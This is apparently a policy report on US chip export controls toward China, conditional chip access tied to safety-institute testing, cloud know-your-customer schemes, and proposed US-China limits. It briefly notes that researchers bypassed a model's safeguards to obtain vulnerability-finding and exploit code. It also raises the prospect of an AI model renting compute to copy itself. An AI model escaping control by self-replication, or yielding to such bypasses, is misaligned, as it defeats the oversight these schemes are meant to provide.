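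The Institute for Progress (IFP) then adds H200 sales, assuming that Chinese buyers would spend as much on them as on a Blackwell variant in its earlier report, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. A training cluster of H200s gives about 70% as much 8-bit performance per dollar as one of B300s. A Chinese developer could therefore match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more, and IFP assumes that the Chinese government would contribute up to $15 billion. For many kinds of inference, the H200 costs little more to use than a Blackwell because inference depends mainly on memory speed.

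| Case | US advantage if nobody uses FP4 | US advantage if FP4 is fully used |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, least favourable to China | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, most favourable to China | 1.3 | 2.1 |

IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2, but its main text gives 1.3. The text also links the lower range for H200 sales to full use of FP4, which must be a mistake, because FP4 mostly speeds up chips that American companies have.

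The outcome depends heavily on whether chip factories can expand, because H200s and Blackwells compete for much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity. Suppose China makes 1 unit of compute and the United States gets 21. If Nvidia can produce extra chips for China, Chinese companies have to import about 15 units to reduce the American lead to 1.3 to 1. If every unit sold to China would otherwise have gone to an American customer, they need fewer than 9.

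The baseline looks reasonable. Epoch AI's 2026 forecasts for Nvidia and Huawei give a ratio of about 26 to 1, although Nvidia sells many of its chips outside the United States and other American companies make chips too. Anthropic cites another study that puts the advantage at about 11 times if Washington tightens its controls. These estimates measure different things, but in all of them the United States is far ahead when it doesn't sell advanced chips to China.

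The figure of 1.2 is less useful as a guide to current policy, because Washington has not allowed unlimited sales. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that a few hundred thousand H200s would matter much less than several million, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without restrictions. IFP (2026) later estimated that the January rule, with its 50% cap, could allow up to a million chips, which would give Chinese developers about four times as much compute as Chinese factories could make that year. On the illustrative scale above, China would then have 5 units to the American 21. The United States would lose much of its lead but still have about four times as much compute as China.

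IFP's ratio also leaves out the chips each country already has, and it assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies buy as many chips as they can afford. Nobody knows how to convert the ratio into months of lead in model quality.

### The arguments for selling

Huang has been the leading advocate of sales. Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, reports that he persuaded Trump to drop the ban on the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, by arguing that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it does without them. When Washington approved the H200, Nvidia said the terms struck "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" and would help it compete worldwide, according to the news site IBTimes UK. The administration argues that sales will keep China "addicted" to American products and hold back its efforts to make better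 chips, according to *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a New York Times opinion piece that disputes that argument.

Supporters of sales also say that the revenue pays for American research. *The Nvidia way*, an article on Trump's decision, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that H200 sales to China could bring Nvidia $10 billion to $15 billion a year. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $130 billion and spent about a tenth of it on research and development. At that rate, sales to China would add $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year for research, useful but hardly decisive for a company of this size. The gain is smaller if factories are already running at full capacity, because chips made for China would then replace chips Nvidia could have sold to other customers.

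Beijing can also cut off this revenue. IFP reports that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of two downgraded Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. They had not restricted the H200 at that point, and IFP expected Chinese companies to want it because China made nothing as good. But Nvidia cannot plan its research around sales that Beijing may block.

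The argument about dependence is stronger. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to another make of chip is slow and expensive. Huawei's software malfunctions often, and it would improve faster if China's best engineers had to use it every day. If the United States sold them Nvidia chips, it might keep them from debugging Huawei's software. IFP takes this objection seriously but thinks it comes too late, because the Chinese government has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, and a training run failed as a result.

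Chinese companies and the Chinese government have different priorities on chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from a research group at Georgetown University, describes a "buy" camp in China that says the country needs the most advanced chips available or its AI will fall badly behind. The New York Times piece says that Chinese companies were eager to buy the H200, while reports appeared within days that China would invest another $70 billion in making its own chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who wanted American chips and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's move to self-sufficiency. If that executive is right, China can use Nvidia's chips for a few years without becoming dependent on them.

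Selling chips to China to reduce demand for Huawei's has a similar problem. Chinese factories can't make enough Huawei chips to meet Chinese demand, so IFP expects American sales to add to China's total compute without replacing much of Huawei's production. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei through procurement rules and restrictions on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. China's big programmes to build up its chip industry began before the American controls, as Anthropic notes, so ending the controls would probably not end the programmes.

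The argument for selling chips would be stronger if Chinese factories could expand quickly, because lost sales would then go to Huawei and the money would help it improve. IFP's case against selling depends on the United States and its allies continuing to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, so it is partly an argument for enforcing the equipment controls.

Beijing thus weakens the case for sales when it discourages Nvidia purchases, since this reduces the revenue and prevents the dependence that sales are meant to create. But it also weakens the strongest warning against sales, because the American advantage will not fall close to 1.2 if the Chinese government limits how many H200s its companies buy.

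Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who oppose tight controls, argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading by controlling exports. Chatham House likewise says that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Few supporters of denial would dispute this, because they mostly aim to slow China down. Whether the delay outweighs the controls' drawbacks depends on how long it lasts and what the United States does in the meantime.

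AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a middle course in which the United States would sell only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, and would limit the number. American companies could then compete with Huawei without letting Chinese developers benefit from faster progress in American chip design. The H200 would have failed this test when Trump approved it. By IFP's comparison, it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei did not plan to match it before late 2027.

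### Whether export controls count as AI safety

Two of the arguments for denial, buying time and limiting the number of frontier developers, come from people who worry about AI itself as well as China. Some of them call export controls a form of AI safety. Zilan Qian objected in the essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, summarises Qian's argument and rejects its conclusion.

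According to the reply, Qian mainly argues that the controls are not AI safety and that treating them as such harms safety work in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who tell Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assume that any sensible person would support it. The Chinese colleagues see this as a policy against their own country. Qian cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position. If "safety" comes to include holding China back, Chinese researchers and officials have reason to distrust other proposals Americans make in the name of safety.

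"Silicon Ranch" agrees that the researchers behaved foolishly and argues that their reasoning was incomplete. They reasoned that the spread of powerful AI raises the risk of catastrophe and export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support export controls. This leaves out who gets to keep the technology. Controls create "those with chips and those without", and people who agree that few should have powerful AI will still disagree about who the few should be. "Silicon Ranch" considers the controls political for this reason, but accepts that they still reduce the risk.

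The reply compares AI to nuclear weapons. A state can try to stop others from getting the bomb and still work with them on reactor safety. The author prefers controls with talks to controls alone, and controls alone to talks alone. Different organisations can handle the controls and the talks, so that Chinese researchers don't have to discuss safety with the people who write the restrictions. Chinese developers and officials also have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe, whatever Americans tell them.

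The author also makes a large concession to Qian by accepting that safety may not require limits on Chinese frontier models today, because current models seem well below the level of real danger. The United States could therefore refuse to sell chips but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. But in November 2026 BIS put such access under licence. The claim about danger is also hard to maintain now that Mythos Preview can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

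The reaction to Amodei's September essay supports Qian's point about the label. Amodei argued for both slowing AI down and controlling chips, and the response in China concentrated on the controls. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) presented his proposals as an attempt to protect Anthropic's business. In *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics suggests that competition from Chinese open-source models may explain Amodei's position. Anthropic does stand to gain if its Chinese competitors lack chips, as Nvidia does from selling to them.

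State media might well have attacked the essay under any label, so this is weak evidence about how Chinese researchers respond in private. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, because controls can reduce a risk even if presenting them to Chinese colleagues as a shared safety project is a bad idea. Whether controls do reduce the risk depends largely on whether the argument about time is right.

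### Whether the time goes to safety

Denying China chips slows Chinese developers but not American ones, so by itself it does not delay the first dangerous system. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies six months later. If export controls delay the Chinese companies by another year, the American lead grows from six months to 18, but the first system still arrives in January 2028.

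The longer lead can improve safety in two ways. American developers can hold back for up to 18 months without being overtaken by Chinese ones, while they test their models and fix what they find. Or they can go ahead, and defenders can use the 18 months to prepare before China has the same capability. Anthropic gives an example of the second. It released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

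Holding back is the harder of the two, and a lead does not guarantee it. In the good outcome Anthropic describes in *2028*, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If American developers were using the lead to be cautious, it would be shrinking. *2028* also argues that compute advantages compound, because frontier models increasingly help to develop their successors. This gives a company that is ahead a strong reason to keep going.

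Chatham House says the extra time is instead meant to let the United States advance its own AI capabilities. People have also continued to use China as a reason not to regulate, despite a large American lead in compute. In an earlier company statement, Amodei responded to the claim that state AI laws would put China ahead. He said the real danger was filling China's data centres with American chips, and named the Republican senator Tom Cotton among those who agreed.

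Ordinary safety rules may slow American AI development so little that the United States could adopt them without first tightening export controls. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A longer lead matters more for a serious slowdown, which would set the United States back by months. Most people who want a complete pause want China to join it, and a lead would at most help bring about that agreement.

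Some insiders think American companies are simply racing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). His account alone does not establish how the companies use their time, but it fits their incentives. Each American developer's closest competitors are other American developers, which export controls do not slow.

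A few days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models and "make wise use of the time we gain". Combined with his request for tighter controls, this completes the argument: China falls further behind, and American developers use part of their lead to be careful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for coordination with China on a slower pace. Trump answered on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

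In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and listed steps that Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily. Voluntary steps are limited because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors long before any Chinese company catches up.

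## Making access to chips depend on cooperation with safety institutes

Opening a model to outside testers can delay its release and reveal faults of a kind that competitors never have to disclose. Governments that control chips could let a developer buy or rent large amounts of compute only while it cooperates with a safety institute. Under this arrangement, called conditional access, a developer qualifies for chips by its conduct, rather than mostly by where its parent company is headquartered, as under current export controls.

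### What developers allow now

The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and tests models under agreements with individual developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that its staff can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block.

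An executive order of 2 June 2026 also lets developers offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the threshold for coverage is classified. Both the agreements and the 30-day preview are voluntary.

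Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar access but recently lost some of it. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. According to the Financial Times, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

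Reports emerged three weeks later that both OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from AISI (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, when Mythos 5.1 was already out.

The public record does not show how common such cases are. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says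 top research group* (2026)). Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act lets the AI Office demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

The most recent American commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The Accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

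| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for these controls into effect internally |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and review whether it is complying |

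The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five promises gives CAISI or any other public body a right to examine a model. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's cloud computing, have not signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, but for now a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

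### Belfield's scheme

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has worked out in some detail how chips could back up such promises. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) starts from a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would rise over time so that it covers only a few models. He would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but governments often learn of these only after a developer has trained or even released a model, whereas compute is known in advance.

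A developer planning a training run above the threshold would first notify the government. As models become more dangerous, it would also have to submit a risk assessment setting out what the model will probably be able to do and how the developer will protect and test it. Belfield compares this to the safety case for a nuclear power station, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Independent assessors could comment on the risk assessment. Eventually the developer might need a regulator's approval before starting the run, as companies already do for rocket launches.

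The developer would also have to tell the government how it protects the model's weights from theft, and these protections would become stricter over time. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. When he wrote, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest levels are meant to stop hostile states, and a company would probably need help from its own country's intelligence agencies to reach them.

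While the run is under way, auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and later they might inspect the sites. This is meant to find large undeclared runs. The authorities could stop such a run and punish both the developer and the data centre.

Finally, safety institutes test the model, ideally both during and after training. The regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training.

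A developer that refuses to take part would not be allowed to accumulate the chips it needs for a frontier run. Belfield argues that this is a strong incentive because the newest chips are scarce. He also argues that the burden on industry would be small, as he expects the rules to affect only a handful of companies, each making one or two frontier runs a year.

Parts of this plan are out of date. Belfield presented his steps as extensions of existing duties, but several of those duties came from the 2023 American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States would therefore have to re-establish the first steps. Developers also release models more often than he assumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, which leaves little time for a long assessment of each version. Belfield says the case for his scheme would be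 much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many distant sites.

A regulator would also have to define cooperation. Anthropic never refused ENISA outright, but ENISA's testers got the model months late. Another developer might hand over a model on time with all its safeguards on, and testers would learn little about its underlying abilities. RUSI notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. If a company can lose its chip supply for not cooperating, the rule needs to specify how early testers get a model, in what form and for how long.

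### Enforcement through cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a government could also work through the companies that rent them out. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a scheme modeled on banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. At the time, American cloud companies had no such duty, even for customers who used huge numbers of advanced chips.

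Under their scheme, a cloud company would check the identity of any customer whose computing exceeds a threshold. It would keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could require the company to refuse or suspend service. The checks would also confirm that the customer is a real legal entity, partly because an AI model might try to rent computing power to copy itself.

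Cloud companies already have most of the information they need, since they bill by the chip-hour. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier (10^15 FLOP per second at 40%), one chip does 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. A company can spot a customer of this size from its own invoices without looking at the customer's data or code.

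Suspending service is also much more precise than refusing to sell chips. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back, and the buyer can combine it with others. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time or limit how much compute it uses. Egan and Heim preferred these controls to a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would take business from American companies and encourage China to build its own capacity. Citing *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, Belfield also suggests that companies hosting large training runs should help manage the risks.

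A customer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work between several cloud companies. To catch this, the companies would have to share information about their customers, and Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law. Developers with their own data centres are a harder problem. Google, Meta and SpaceX don't need to rent from anybody, and Google and Microsoft are large cloud providers. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could monitor and record their internal use under the same rules. But a company is unlikely to suspend its own service, so the government would need another way to check on it and stop it.

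### How much the penalty would hurt

A developer that loses access to new chips falls further behind the longer the loss lasts. Suppose several developers each have 300,000 H100-equivalents, one loses the right to acquire more, and the others triple their compute every year. That pace is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre doubles every seven months, which is slightly more than threefold a year.

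| Time since the cut-off | Each rival's compute (H100-equivalents) | Excluded firm's compute as a share of a rival's | Time the excluded firm needs for a run that takes a rival three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300,000 | Equal | 3 months |
| 1 year | 900,000 | One third | 9 months |
| 2 years | 2,700,000 | One ninth | 27 months |

After a year, the excluded firm needs nine months to match its rivals' largest runs, which is about as long as a run can last and still make economic sense. After two years, it can't compete at the frontier. Belfield similarly argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. A developer that expects a cut-off to last would probably rather let an institute test its models.

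But the firm falls behind only relative to its rivals, because its own algorithms still improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after one year the same 300,000 chips can train a model that would have needed 900,000 at the start. The firm could therefore still reach whatever capability worried the testers, but later than its rivals.

Denying a firm new chips does almost nothing about a model that already exists. The firm can keep running the model on the chips it has, and anyone who steals the weights needs only a few dozen chips to run a copy. A government that learns that a model is dangerous can't wait two years for a chip shortage to take effect, so it needs the power to stop the model's release or use.

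The threat also has to be credible. A two-year cut-off could ruin a leading American company along with its investors and customers, so the company might reasonably bet that the US government would back down first. Shorter or partial penalties, such as a cap on new purchases until a test is complete, would do less damage and might be more credible. Developers can also stockpile chips if the government announces the rules long before they apply.

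### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's international proposal applies the same condition to states. Its two parts are modelled on the institutions that govern nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear material and inspects whether states follow them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not accept those safeguards. For AI, an International AI Agency would set standards for frontier development and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

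The agreement would need few members at first, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Belfield would start with a registry of advanced chips, based on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have its own identifier and a chain-of-custody record showing who is responsible for it, so that its last registered holder would be held accountable if it disappeared. Random audits would check the records, and chips might later carry hardware features that reveal their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only after all these steps.

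States with their own safety rules would have a reason to join, because they would not want a neighbour to become a "compute haven" that attracts developers by having no rules, as a tax haven attracts companies. Once the agreement existed, other states would join to keep their supply of chips.

Belfield acknowledges the objection that the agreement copies the unequal structure of the NPT, which allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. He expects that large importers without an effective safety regime, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the limits, and he concedes that China might see the agreement as hostile. His main reply is that critics should compare the agreement with existing export controls, not with free trade in chips. The controls already affect the whole world, both American parties support them, and they won't go away soon. They shut China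 out whatever it does, while the agreement would give it a way to regain access.

This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Since January 2026 Nvidia has been able to apply to sell H200s to China without any test of the buyer's models, so for those chips the agreement would add a condition. The reply still holds for Blackwell chips, which the United States refuses to sell to China on any terms.

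The reply also doesn't settle who could enforce the agreement against the United States. Every member would formally have to meet the agency's standards, but if Washington ignored them, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying the country that designs most of the chips. That is hard to imagine, since Belfield says elsewhere in the paper that Washington's East Asian allies depend on it for their defence against China. He thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies without China, so it would not by itself put the United States and China under the same duties.

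### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export law to force an American developer to cooperate. The government restricted models, not chips, but this is the closest thing so far to a real case of conditional access.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)).

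The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

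The order was an "is-informed" letter to a single company, a method BIS had used for Nvidia's H20 a year earlier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

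Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also held for years that using software over a network is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters didn't think BIS already had it. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries was also an odd basis for a licence requirement covering all foreigners. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

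The government relaxed the order on 26 June to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew it completely on 30 June. BIS publicly based this decision on its evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave more detail in a letter, which, according to Sobhan, said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

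Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government earlier access before release, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

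These promises cover much of what Belfield wanted from the last stage of his scheme, and the government got them in 18 days. A cut-off from new chips would barely have affected Anthropic in that time, while the ban on its newest models immediately lost it customers. The order may also have influenced other developers. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though no order to it has been made public.

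The order was much less successful as a way of making rules. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that CAISI already tests what models can do, but no published standard says which results lead to which restrictions. One possible standard would restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other models don't. Another would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic assumes the first standard in its defence. Hoefer thinks the second is easier to apply and has a serious argument behind it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But the second standard could cover nearly every frontier model.

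James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the government exaggerated the risk and that the order damaged trust in American suppliers. Foreign customers had lost a product overnight without explanation, and some would look for alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models. If many switch, fewer of the world's AI users will depend on models that CAISI can test.

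Anthropic also promised its cooperation to the government that had made the threat. Its promises in June concerned American agencies, and in September it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. There is no evidence that the promises led to that decision, but The Next Web reports that British officials saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. A British institute can't count on American pressure to get it access to American models.

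### Legal authority

A domestic scheme like Belfield's would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. Export law covers goods and technology that go abroad or to foreigners, so when Nvidia sells chips to an American company for a data centre in Texas, BIS normally has nothing to license. The June order therefore does not show that Washington could legally do the same with chips at home.

A legislature willing to pass such an act could also require testing directly, and either fine developers that refuse or forbid them to release untested models. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to evaluate models, regardless of who supplies the chips. So a government may not need to control chips to regulate companies in its own territory.

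Making access to chips conditional still has three advantages. A rich company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but money doesn't help if nobody will sell it chips. A developer also has to order chips long before it trains a model with them, so a condition on purchases applies earlier than a condition on release. And a government can use its control of chips to put pressure on foreign developers that its courts can't reach. The United States already has most of the legal authority it needs to do this. It could, for example, require a safety evaluation by an approved institute as a condition of an H200 licence.

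### Chips that developers already have or design

Existing stocks of chips would weaken the threat for at least the first year. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had access to enough chips at the end of 2025 for ten simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. A scheme that applied only to new purchases would not affect these chips. Having cloud companies suspend access would work faster against developers that rent chips, as OpenAI largely does, but not against those with their own data centres.

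Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, so a condition on Nvidia's sales would not stop them from getting more chips. The US government would have to apply the rule to TSMC, which makes chips for nearly everyone. This seems feasible, since BIS already requires foundries to presume that advanced chips are restricted until a designer shows otherwise, and Belfield's registry includes both TSMC and Alphabet, Google's parent company. But TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so the Taiwanese government would have to help enforce a rule about how American companies behave in the United States.

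### Staff and money

If a developer can't release a model or buy chips until an institute has finished its tests, every delay at the institute becomes expensive. CAISI is small for such a role. News Times puts its 2026 funding at about $10 million, while AISI is backed by £360 million in government money. The two figures may not cover the same period, but AISI is clearly much larger. Most frontier developers, however, are in the United States, where CAISI is based.

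Hoefer also doubts that American agencies have the expertise to judge how much a new model adds to what adversaries can already do, which requires up-to-date knowledge of models around the world. Developers can lend staff and computing power, as Anthropic has promised, but then the testers depend on the company they are testing. Private auditors could take on some of the work. The Accord will soon create demand for them, but an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient.

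A government that wanted to make access to chips conditional on testing would therefore have to expand its institute first. Otherwise it would either delay models needlessly or approve them without examining them properly.

### Political misuse

A government that can cut a developer off from chips can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. RUSI describes how the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Another department issued the export order later, and it may have had nothing to do with the dispute. But outsiders couldn't tell, because the threshold was secret, the letter was unpublished and there was no published standard.

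RUSI warns that developers are in a weak position when they negotiate with the government one by one, and that officials can influence what developers offer. A company might accept military work, or change how its models discuss politics, to protect its supply of chips. Favouritism is also possible, since early access and trusted-partner status are commercially valuable. But the voluntary system also creates bias, because an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism of them. Mandatory access would remove that reason.

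The usual protections would help: criteria published in advance, written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal to a court, and an institute that doesn't answer to the officials who buy military AI. Anthropic's June statement asked for something similar, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June executive order isn't transparent in this sense, because its threshold is classified.

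Even a fair process would slow American developers down, and their Chinese competitors would not have to go through it. Companies would use this to argue against any strict version of the scheme, and their argument would be hard to answer as long as the duties applied in only one of the two countries.

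## The case for limits that bind the United States and China equally

That argument would be much weaker if Chinese developers had the same duties as American ones. "Equal terms" means rules that impose the same limits, duties and inspections on developers in both countries. There is no single agreed plan. Some proposals would freeze the number of chips each country has, some would cap the size of training runs, and some would let both countries buy as many chips as they like if they accept inspection. Most come from researchers, think tanks and bloggers. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in which their officials could discuss such ideas, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

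The AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, published the most detailed proposal, "Plan A", in *AI 2040* in July 2026. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the proposal, summarises the steps. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on safety, and resumes only around 2040.

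### Imposed and negotiated limits

Export controls limit what China can get, and they are unilateral because the United States imposes them without China's consent. The states bound by a negotiated restriction have accepted it, usually in return for something.

| | Unilateral restriction | Negotiated restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The restricting state, here mostly BIS | Both governments |
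| Whom it binds | Sellers of chips, and through them Chinese buyers | Governments and developers in both countries |
| What the restricted side gets in return | Nothing, or some chips at a price the other side sets | A matching limit on its rival, and perhaps chips or money |
| What information it shares | Whatever its companies must disclose to get a licence | Numbers and locations of chips, and access for inspectors |
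| What it does to its own chip industry | Expands it as fast as possible | Opens it to inspection, and has less reason to hurry |
| What follows a breach | Penalties for the seller or buyer | The other side may suspend its own obligations |
| How a new government can undo it | By changing its own rule | By withdrawing, which frees the other side too |

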